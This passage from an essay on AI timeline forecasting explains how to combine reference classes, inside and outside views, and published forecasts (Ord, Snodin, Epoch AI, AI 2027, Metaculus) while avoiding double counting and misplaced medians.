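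The new ranges were narrower than those of the raw models, and the IPCC called them very likely, meaning a probability of at least 90%. For the highest-emission scenario the range was 2.4 to 4.8 °C, similar to the IPCC's old 66% range, though the two aren't strictly comparable because the scenario and the baseline period had changed. The IPCC could assign the higher probability because it had independent evidence about where the models were wrong.

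A forecaster with four reference classes has nothing like the transient climate response to check them against. Copying the IPCC's factor of 1.72 would be a mistake, because it would widen the linear pool's standard deviation to almost 26 years and put about 11% of the probability in the past. The forecaster can still follow the IPCC in asking what the spread leaves out, and in replacing a judgement with a measurement when one becomes available.

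### Ord's argument for broad timelines

Ord's essay *Broad Timelines* (2026) makes the most direct recent argument for wide distributions over AI dates. He argues that people should have a broad distribution rather than short or long timelines, because well-informed people continue to disagree and the evidence is too weak to settle the matter. To hold a narrow distribution, you would have to think it very unlikely that some of your peers see things more clearly than you do.

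Ord adds that many of these people have broad distributions. Kokotajlo is known for short timelines, yet his 80% interval for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. His most likely year is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that it will have happened by then. Ord's own forecast is for transformative AI, which he defines roughly as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years from now.

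Ord suggests that one could do a lot worse than a mixture, or linear pool, of the 2023 forecasts of Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil. This pool would be too wide if each distribution already had the right width, but experts' distributions seldom do. It also can't account for an error that all three share. Ord reports that Kokotajlo's distribution has since moved later and Erdil's earlier. That would make sense if each had made a separate error that averaging partly cancels, although two people changing their minds is weak evidence.

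Ord argues that a broad distribution doesn't justify picking whichever date you like from within the range. For example, a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year would be irresponsible to plan as if it won't. Ord also divides Kokotajlo's distribution by US presidential term, with 28% in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later. A planner who prepared only for the most likely term would ignore 65% of the probability.

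The replies were mostly about how to act. One commenter agreed that the distribution should be wide but thought most people should still focus on short timelines, partly because work aimed at short timelines has more influence. The commenter put the chance of fully automated AI research at 25% within 2.5 years and 50% within 5. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader of Ord found the core premise obvious but its implications surprisingly clarifying.

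Another commenter said that Ord should have narrowed his uncertainty at least to something like Lifland's estimate, whose median the commenter put in 2035 or 2036. The commenter mainly argued that the goals of AI safety work are the same whatever the date. That is a reason to care less about timelines, but it doesn't show that the evidence supports a narrower distribution.

A more useful criticism was about how the event is defined. Ord introduces transformative AI with three examples: AI that could take over, AI that has made half of people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the rate of technological progress. A commenter thought these could be years apart and would want three separate, partly dependent distributions. Some of the width in a forecast of "transformative AI" may therefore come from the vagueness of the question. A forecaster should remove that part by defining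 the event more precisely before deciding how much to widen the distribution for shared errors.

### Errors with a direction

Widening a distribution does not correct a misplaced median. If the median stays at 32 years, the chance of the event by year 20 cannot exceed 50%, however wide the distribution is. If the reference classes all give timelines that are too long, the forecaster has to move the median earlier.

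Suppose the right forecast for the running example is a normal curve centred on year 20 with a standard deviation of 15 years, and the forecaster's curve has the same width but is centred on year 32. If the centre stays at year 32, the best standard deviation is 19.2 years, because the variance then includes the squared error of 12 years. This widening removes only 23% of the extra expected log loss caused by the misplaced centre, while moving the centre to year 20 would remove all of it.

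Some evidence suggests that forecasts of AI progress have had this kind of error. CeSIA reports that superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, predicted that AI systems would score 57% on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, by June 2022. (The chapter mistakenly calls the benchmark MATH.) The actual score was 68%, which they had rated extremely unlikely. Wider intervals would have made 68% less surprising, but would have given the same extra probability to 46%, which is equally far below the forecast.

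In a 2026 report on what experts and superforecasters think about the future of AI research, the Forecasting Research Institute said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Consulting more experts with the same tendency won't correct the median, and neither will widening each expert's distribution around the same centre.

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive have also moved in one direction. Ord cites a graph in which the average forecast on Metaculus fell from about 50 years away to about 5 over five years. The passage of time accounts for 5 years of that fall, so the forecasters as a group moved their estimated date about 40 years earlier. In surveys of AI researchers, timelines became about 30% shorter between 2022 and 2023. These revisions suggest that many people's earlier forecasts were too late for the same reason, but AGI hasn't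 arrived yet, so the newer forecasts could be the mistaken ones.

The size of the shift is also unclear. Benchmark scores can rise faster than the ability to do useful work, so forecasters who underestimated the scores may not have overestimated the time to AGI by as much. Forecasters who have already shortened their timelines in response to these surprises may have corrected the error, and a further shift would then count the same evidence twice. A forecaster should look for errors that remain in the current estimate, and move the centre only part of the way if the direction of the error is clear but its size isn't.

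### Widening towards a preferred answer

A forecaster who widens the distribution by judgement can choose the adjustment to get the answer they want. In the running example, standard deviations of 16.7 and 24.4 years are both defensible, but under the normal curve the first gives a 9% chance of the event by year 10 and the second gives 18%. Someone who wants urgent preparations can choose the wider distribution and call this humility, while someone who wants to wait can choose the same distribution and emphasise its late end, and neither has to argue that the event will actually come early or late.

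General appeals to uncertainty are especially easy to misuse because they conflict. "The future is hard to predict" is a reason to spread probability more widely, which raises the chance that something extraordinary will happen very soon. "People who predict extraordinary things very soon are usually wrong" is a reason to lower that chance. A forecaster who cites only one of these shifts the forecast earlier or later without saying so. A forecaster can respect both by widening mainly on the late side, but this also shifts the forecast later, and the forecaster should say so.

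A very wide forecast is also hard to prove wrong. An interval of 3 to 100 years will probably contain the date of transformative AI whether or not the forecaster knows anything about the subject. Making a forecast too wide discards information that planners could use, but it is usually a smaller mistake than making it too narrow. With normal distributions, using a standard deviation of 24.4 years when 15.0 is correct increases the expected log loss by about half as much as using 15.0 when 24.4 is correct. This justifies leaning somewhat towards the wider option when the evidence is balanced.

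The best protection is to list the shared errors, with ranges in years, before calculating how they change the forecast. A forecaster who has already seen an adjustment move the chance by year 10 from 7% to 15% will find it hard to judge the adjustment on its merits. Having a second person estimate the ranges without seeing the class centres helps for the same reason. If the two people disagree about the size of an error, the forecaster can calculate the result with each estimate.

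Forecasters should also publish the distribution before and after the adjustment. The commenter who favoured short timelines described a version of this. Deferring to other experts made their distribution a bit wider and its median later, but they usually stated probabilities closer to their own view, to avoid "deference cascades". If everyone published only forecasts already adjusted towards other people's, the forecasts would agree more closely and contain less independent information. Readers who widened or narrowed their distributions based on that agreement would be counting the same few judgements many times.

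## Adding the inside view

A forecaster who has corrected the outside view still has to account for what is known about the machine itself. In the running example, the shared-error model with ρ = 0.5 gives an outside view centred on 32 years, with a standard deviation of 16.7 years. Suppose the inside view, based on the engineers' plans and recent progress, is centred on 12 years, with a standard deviation of 8. The chance of the event within ten years is then 9% under the outside view and 40% under the inside view.

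A forecaster can pull the inside-view estimate towards the class average, use that estimate as new evidence in Bayes' rule, or average the two distributions. The central estimates from these methods range from 14 to 22 years because each method makes different assumptions about the errors in the two views.

### Regression toward the class mean

In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky proposed a correction for experts' estimates. The expert makes an intuitive estimate from the details of the case, and the analyst then moves it towards the average of the reference class:

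corrected estimate = class average + r × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Here r is the correlation between the expert's past predictions and the outcomes. The forecast is the expert's estimate if r is 1 and the class average if r is 0.

Suppose an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, and similar books sell 4,000 on average. If nobody has kept a record of the editor's predictions, the analyst can estimate how often the editor would correctly pick which of two books will sell more. Kahneman and Tversky estimated r, the correlation between predictions and outcomes, as 2p − 1, where p is that proportion. An editor who would be right 80% of the time has an r of 0.6, so the corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800 copies. This conversion is rough. If predictions and sales are both normally distributed, being right 80% of the time implies a correlation of 0.81, and the corrected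 estimate is about 10,500.

The formula works because people tend to match their prediction to the strength of their impression. An editor who thinks a manuscript is better than 95% of the others will predict that it outsells 95% of them. Because these predictions vary as widely as actual sales but are only partly accurate, books with extreme predictions usually sell closer to the average than the editor expected.

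In the running example, an r of 0.6 gives 32 + 0.6 × (12 − 32) = 20 years. With normal distributions, the remaining variance is (1 − r²) × 277 = 177, so the standard deviation is 13.3 years.

Regression corrects predictions that are too extreme, but it doesn't correct optimism that affects every prediction. Kahneman's curriculum team estimated that it would need about two years, and the class average was 8.5 years. With an r of 0.6, the formula gives 4.6 years, but the team took about eight. If engineers' plans for this kind of machine are typically ten years too early, the forecaster should first add ten years to the inside estimate, raising it from 12 to 22. The formula then gives 26 years instead of 20.

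### Updating the outside view by Bayes' rule

A Bayesian forecaster starts from the outside view and treats the inside view as a noisy reading of the date. If the errors of the two views are independent and follow a normal distribution, each view gets a weight in inverse proportion to its variance:

combined centre = (32/277 + 12/64) / (1/277 + 1/64) = 15.8 years

combined variance = 1 / (1/277 + 1/64) = 52

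The inside view gets 81% of the weight, and the standard deviation of the result is 7.2 years, smaller than that of either view.

This calculation assumes that the stated width of the inside view is correct, although people's intervals are usually too narrow. If the inside view's true standard deviation is 16 years instead of 8, its weight falls to 52%, and the combined forecast is 21.6 years with a standard deviation of 11.5. A forecaster should therefore check the width of the inside view before considering subtler problems.

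The calculation also assumes that the errors of the two views are unrelated. They are probably related even if the views share no data, because an unforeseeable event such as a fire or a war would delay the machine and make both forecasts too early by the same number of years. If unforeseeable events move the date with a standard deviation of 6.3 years, the errors have a covariance of 40 and a correlation of 0.3. Applying the covariance weights for overlapping classes then gives a combined forecast of 13.8 years with a standard deviation of 7.9.

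Correlation moves the result towards the inside view because it leaves the outside view with less to add. At a correlation of 0.48, the ratio of the two standard deviations, the outside view gets no weight. This is right if the engineers have already made full use of the records of similar machines, since combining their forecast with the outside view would then count those records twice. Anyone applying Bayes' rule should first ask the engineers whether they have already lengthened their estimate because such projects usually run late.

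### Averaging the two distributions

An equal mixture of the two views has a mean of 22 years and a standard deviation of 16.5 years. Its median is earlier, at 18.5 years, because the outside view has a long tail of late dates.

As with rival reference classes, mixing makes sense if one view is right and the other is largely irrelevant. The LessWrong wiki entry *Inside Outside View* describes someone who can do 20% of a project each day and so expects to finish in five days. But all their earlier projects finished just before the deadline, and this one is due in 30 days. The project will probably take about five days or about 30, and 17 or 18 is less likely than either.

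The weights also change over time, as they do for reference classes. After 15 years without the event, equal starting weights become 29% for the inside view and 71% for the outside view.

| Method | Mean | Standard deviation | 80% interval | Chance by year 10 | Chance by year 20 | Chance by year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside view alone | 32 | 16.7 | 11 to 53 | 9% | 24% | 45% |
| Inside view alone | 12 | 8 | 2 to 22 | 40% | 84% | 99% |
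| Regression, r = 0.6 | 20 | 13.3 | 3 to 37 | 23% | 50% | 77% |
| Bayes' rule, independent errors | 15.8 | 7.2 | 7 to 25 | 21% | 72% | 98% |
| Bayes' rule, error correlation 0.3 | 13.8 | 7.9 | 4 to 24 | 31% | 78% | 98% |
| Equal mixture | 22 | 16.5 | 4 to 46 | 25% | 54% | 72% |

The methods give similar chances that the event happens within ten years, from 21% to 31%. They differ much more on the chance that it takes more than 30 years, which is 28% with the mixture but only 2% with Bayes' rule. Any of them will do for deciding whether to prepare soon, but anyone planning for a possible long wait has to decide what they believe about the two views.

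To use regression, the forecaster needs some idea of how well inside views have predicted outcomes within the class. To use Bayes' rule, the forecaster must believe that both views carry information about this machine, that the views' stated widths are right, and that they know roughly how the errors are related. To use a mixture, the forecaster must believe that one view could make the other irrelevant.

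The distance between the two centres helps somewhat in choosing. If both views are sound and their errors are independent, the difference between their centres has a standard deviation of 18.5 years, so a gap of 20 years is unremarkable. A gap of 50 years would suggest that at least one view is badly wrong, and a compromise would then be hard to defend.

Many forecasters will believe something in between and can combine the methods. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the engineers' reasoning is worthless and a 70% chance that it is a reading with an error correlation of 0.3. Mixing the outside view and the Bayesian result in those proportions gives a mean of 19.3 years and a standard deviation of 14.0, with an 18% chance of a wait longer than 30 years. For a new technology, this seems better than Bayes' rule alone, which doesn't account for the possibility that the engineers have misunderstood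 the problem.

### Counting the same fact twice

A fact about the case can influence both the choice of reference classes and the inside view. If the forecaster then combines the two views as though they were independent, that fact counts twice.

Suppose the engineers build a prototype, and that a prototype at this stage is three times as likely if the machine will arrive within 20 years as if it won't. The outside view gives a 24% chance by year 20, or odds of 0.31. Multiplying the odds by three raises the chance to 48%. But if the forecaster has already raised the outside view to 48% because of the prototype, and then updates on an inside view that also relies on the prototype, the odds triple again and the chance becomes 74%.

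The repetition is harder to notice when the fact affects which classes seem relevant. A forecaster impressed by the prototype might drop the classes centred on 36 and 44 years as too slow for such an active field. The remaining two average 24 years. Even if the width of the outside view stays the same, its equal mixture with the inside view now has a mean of 18 years instead of 22. The gap between the two views also shrinks from 20 years to 12, which makes them look more consistent. The same mistake can make a forecast too late, for example if pessimism about an obstacle leads someone both to choose slow classes and to lengthen the inside view.

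A forecaster can sometimes use the same fact both in choosing a reference class and in the inside view. For example, they need to know that the machine runs on software before putting it in a class of software projects. In the inside view, they can then adjust for whatever distinguishes this project from others in the class, such as a prototype that arrived unusually early for software. They shouldn't adjust again for the general speed of software projects, because the class's record already includes it.

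One safeguard is to choose the classes before studying the details of the case, or to have someone who hasn't seen those details choose them. If it is too late for that, the forecaster can ask, for each main fact behind the inside view, whether the same classes would have seemed relevant without it.

### The LessWrong thread of 2020

In August 2020 the research organisation Ought helped run a thread on LessWrong in which people posted probability distributions for the arrival of human-level AGI. Fourteen users took part, each with their own interpretation of "AGI". An average of their forecasts, weighted by the votes each received, had a median of June 2047.

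One participant, Ethan Perez, built an inside view around "prosaic AGI", or AGI built with methods much like existing ones. He divided the path into three stages with chances of 3/4, 2/3 and 1/2, which multiply to 1/4. He used a uniform distribution as his outside view for the rest of his forecast, but later said he would rather have used the forecast of another user, datscilly.

Datscilly relied mainly on a rule of thumb that something has a 50% chance of lasting at least as long again as it already has. After 64 years of AI research without AGI, the chance of waiting at least t more years is 64/(64 + t), which gives a 25% chance of AGI within 21 years, 50% within 64 and 75% within 192. This is almost exactly Laplace's rule, and it gives the same 20% chance of AGI by 2036 that Davidson later rejected as far too high.

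Someone at Ought then calculated the mixture for Perez:

- 25% on Perez's inside view of prosaic AGI;
- 60% on datscilly's forecast, rescaled so that all of it fell before 2100;
- 15% on AGI arriving after 2100 or never.

The median was 2040, six years earlier than in Perez's original forecast.

The weights look like probabilities of rival scenarios, with 25% matching Perez's chance of prosaic AGI. But datscilly's forecast, which had the 60% weight, combined an outside view with the possibility that current machine learning would scale up to AGI. In that case, datscilly's 50% interval was 2028 to 2045. The mixture therefore counted prosaic AGI twice. If datscilly had also given that scenario a 25% chance, its total weight would have been 25% + 60% × 25% = 40%. To avoid this, the 60% component would have had to cover only worlds in which prosaic AGI fails.

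Nobody in the thread corrected for this, but Perez asked to see each person's forecast from both before and after they read the others', which would help. Another participant noticed only after finishing their forecast that it resembled the group average. That forecast is better evidence than one made while looking at the average.

### Snodin's weights

In 2021 Ben Snodin, a self-described non-expert, spent about 40 hours forecasting transformative AI, which he defined as AI that affects the world's trajectory at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. His inside view began with a 57% chance that AGI would not be transformative. Within the remaining 43%, he gave a 30% chance that neural networks would basically work, and used a more cautious version of a model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra for that case. For the other 70%, he relied on gut feeling.

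Snodin's outside view was a weighted average of other forecasts. Davidson's model got a weight of 30%, with the reference class most like transformative AI. A 2016 survey of AI researchers, people with short timelines, and one forecaster with long timelines each got 10%. Snodin then listed biases that might affect him and adjusted for them by judgement. He shifted the outside view later by seven years. He shifted the inside view later by three years and multiplied its probabilities by 1.1.

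The final forecast gave 20% weight to the adjusted inside view, 40% to the adjusted outside view and 40% to the unadjusted outside view. Snodin kept the unadjusted version because his corrections themselves felt like an inside view. Giving the two outside views equal weight mixes a curve with a copy of itself seven years later. This is nearly the same as moving the whole curve 3.5 years later, and it adds only about 12 to the variance.

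The result was a 5% chance of transformative AI by 2030, about 20% by 2050 and 37% by 2100. Unlike in the running example, the inside view made the forecast later, because it gave only about a 20% chance by 2100. Snodin noted that the weights were fairly arbitrary and that the result depended heavily on them.

He also wrote that both views were "heavily influenced by the community I'm in". Almost all the forecasts in his outside view came from people in that community, who read and discuss each other's work. He did not correct for this, and his adjustments could not have, because they dealt with biases in one direction or another and not with how many independent opinions he had. Giving the outside view 80% of the weight therefore protected him less from the community's errors than one would expect from that number.

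Commenters also pointed out that Snodin had deferred to other people about dates but not about whether AGI would be transformative, where his 57% was far from the usual opinion. One commenter thought even 10% was hard to justify. Snodin answered that the 57% was only an input to his inside view. Another commenter thought he should have chosen forecasters for the quality of their reasoning instead of giving 10% each to "short timelines people" and "long timelines people".

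### Kokotajlo's case against the label

Of the components Snodin named in his outside view, only Davidson's model starts from reference classes. Soon afterwards, Kokotajlo (2021) argued in *Taboo "Outside View"* that people should stop using the term. He had heard it used loosely for things such as averaging several methods and correcting for bias, and he guessed that only about 20% of uses involved reference classes. He listed Cotra's model both among the things people call outside views and among the things they call inside views.

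Kokotajlo mainly worried that these methods benefit from the good reputation of reference class forecasting without deserving it. He also objected to the common recipe of making an outside view and an inside view and weighting them by intuition, which he said Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting tournaments did not support. One reader replied that Tetlock's advice to start from the outside view and adjust sounds very similar. Kokotajlo answered that Tetlock recommends breaking the question into parts, cautiously adjusting the estimate for each part, and then repeating the process from other perspectives, which is different from averaging two finished forecasts.

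A later reviewer of *Taboo "Outside View"* agreed that people should be more specific but opposed permanently banning the term. The reviewer found the distinction between inside and outside views useful and argued that misuse is a poor reason to abandon a term. Kokotajlo called this more moderate position sensible but stood by his own. Another reader defended the broad meaning, arguing that outside views rely on patterns and inside views on mechanisms. Others suggested saying "an outside view", since there is never only one.

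Kokotajlo's practical advice seems right for anyone combining forecasts, whether or not people keep using the label "outside view". If a forecaster writes "Davidson's reference classes, a survey of researchers and the opinions of four people I know" instead of "80% outside view", readers can easily see where the sources overlap. Distinguishing patterns from mechanisms doesn't reveal these overlaps, because a pattern and a mechanism can both depend on the same data.

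### Epoch AI's review

In a 2023 review of published timelines, Epoch AI separated explicit models from forecasts that people had made by judgement. Eight staff members rated how far they trusted each one. Three of the five models took an outside view and together received 47% of the weight, so the combined model forecast was close to an equal mixture of inside and outside views:

| Model | Kind | Weight | Median |
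|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's biological anchors, based on the computation in brains and evolution | inside | 50% | 2052 |
| Davidson's semi-informative priors | outside | 28% | after 2100 |
| Phase transitions in economic history | outside | 16% | after 2100 |
| Rate of past insights in AI | outside | 3% | after 3000 |
| Whole brain emulation | inside | 3% | 2064 |

The linear pool of these models had a median of 2089 and an 80% interval from 2032 to 3022. The interval ends so late because the outside-view models put a lot of probability centuries away. Epoch AI combined the judgement-based forecasts using the geometric mean of odds and got a median of 2045.

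Averaging the two groups, whose medians are 44 years apart, would count the models twice because the groups are not independent. The judgement group includes Cotra's personal forecast, which she derived from her own model, and a forecast by Holden Karnofsky, who drew on several of the models. Together, these forecasts had 29% of the group's weight. Epoch AI did not average the groups. It described the models as suitable for forming a prior and the judgements as suitable for forming a final view.

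The trust ratings were also correlated, at about 0.6 in the published weights. Staff who gave more weight to Cotra's model tended to give more to her personal forecast, although with eight people the correlation depends heavily on one who rated both very highly. Epoch AI reported the pattern but didn't adjust the weights for it.

### The AI 2027 forecast and its successors

The superhuman-coder forecast by Lifland and Jurkovic went further by explicitly modelling one kind of dependence. Their gaps model starts from a benchmark and samples the times needed to close six of the gaps with a correlation of 0.7. If the six times are equally uncertain, this correlation makes the standard deviation of their total about 2.1 times as large as it would be if they were independent.

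They did not publish a similar correction for the dependence between their two models. Both models start from the same estimate of the doubling time of METR's time horizon, with a median of 4.5 months and an 80% interval from 2.5 to 9 months. Both also use the same probabilities that this trend will speed up or slow down. When Lifland revised how both models represent software progress, the median moved 13 months later in the trend model and 8 months later in the gaps model, which was a large part of the change in each.

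The overall forecasts were later than either model:

| Forecaster | Trend model | Gaps model | Overall forecast (80% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Jurkovic | 2027 | 2027 | 2028 (2026 to 2040) |
| FutureSearch | none | 2032 | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

No weighted average of the two models could give these results, because the median of a mixture always lies between the medians of its parts. The forecasters had also made a judgement about factors outside the models, such as geopolitics and the economy. This is a sensible way to deal with an error the models share, since it adjusts the forecast instead of treating the models' agreement as confirmation. Lifland also gave the gaps model significantly more weight than the trend model.

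The project's later forecasts concern the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April 2026 AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. The first reason it listed was the switch to METR's revised set of tasks, which helped move both forecasts.

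In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead added methods based on revenue and on uplift, which is how much AI speeds up work. They wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their timelines had become slightly shorter and that better models and evidence made them somewhat more confident. When forecasts share an input, adding different kinds of data is better than refining the analysis of the old data. Revenue figures don't depend on METR's choice of tasks, so an error in those tasks would not affect them. Both sources could still be biased in the same direction, for example if companies pay for AI that is good at short, well-defined tasks and bad at everything else.

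According to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026), one of its researchers in turn published a simplified version of the AI Futures model to estimate the time until AI research is almost fully automated. Someone who found the two forecasts separately could easily mistake them for independent estimates from two organisations, even though one model is based on the other and METR's measurements were central to the original.

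### Current forecasts

Recent forecasts differ partly because they concern different events. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by an organisation that gives career advice, compares several groups:

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, for AI Futures Project | April 2026 | Automated Coder | 50% by mid-2028 |
| Metaculus users | February 2026 | AGI under four conditions, including robotic skills | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 |
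| Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters | 2023 | AGI | about 28% by 2030 |
| Published AI researchers | 2023 | AI that does every task better or more cheaply than humans | 25% by the early 2030s, 50% by 2047 |

By late July 2026, Metaculus's own question list showed a median of October 2032. The forecasts from 2023 are old for a fast-moving subject, and 80,000 Hours expected that researchers would give earlier dates if asked again.

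Definitions can matter more than the choice of forecaster. The researchers who gave a 50% chance of AI doing every task by 2047 gave only a 20% chance of AI automating all occupations by 2079, although an occupation is little more than a set of tasks. Mixing the Automated Coder forecast directly with the Metaculus one would also be a mistake, because an AI could replace programmers years before it meets the Metaculus condition about robots. Before combining them, a forecaster should estimate the delay between the two events, shift one of the distributions by that amount, and widen it to account for uncertainty about the delay.

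Some people also contributed to more than one of these forecasts. Lifland was one of Samotsvety's leaders before he worked on the AI 2027 forecast, and Samotsvety chose its members partly for their results on Metaculus. A forecaster who averages all three is therefore likely to count some people's judgement and shared assumptions more than once.
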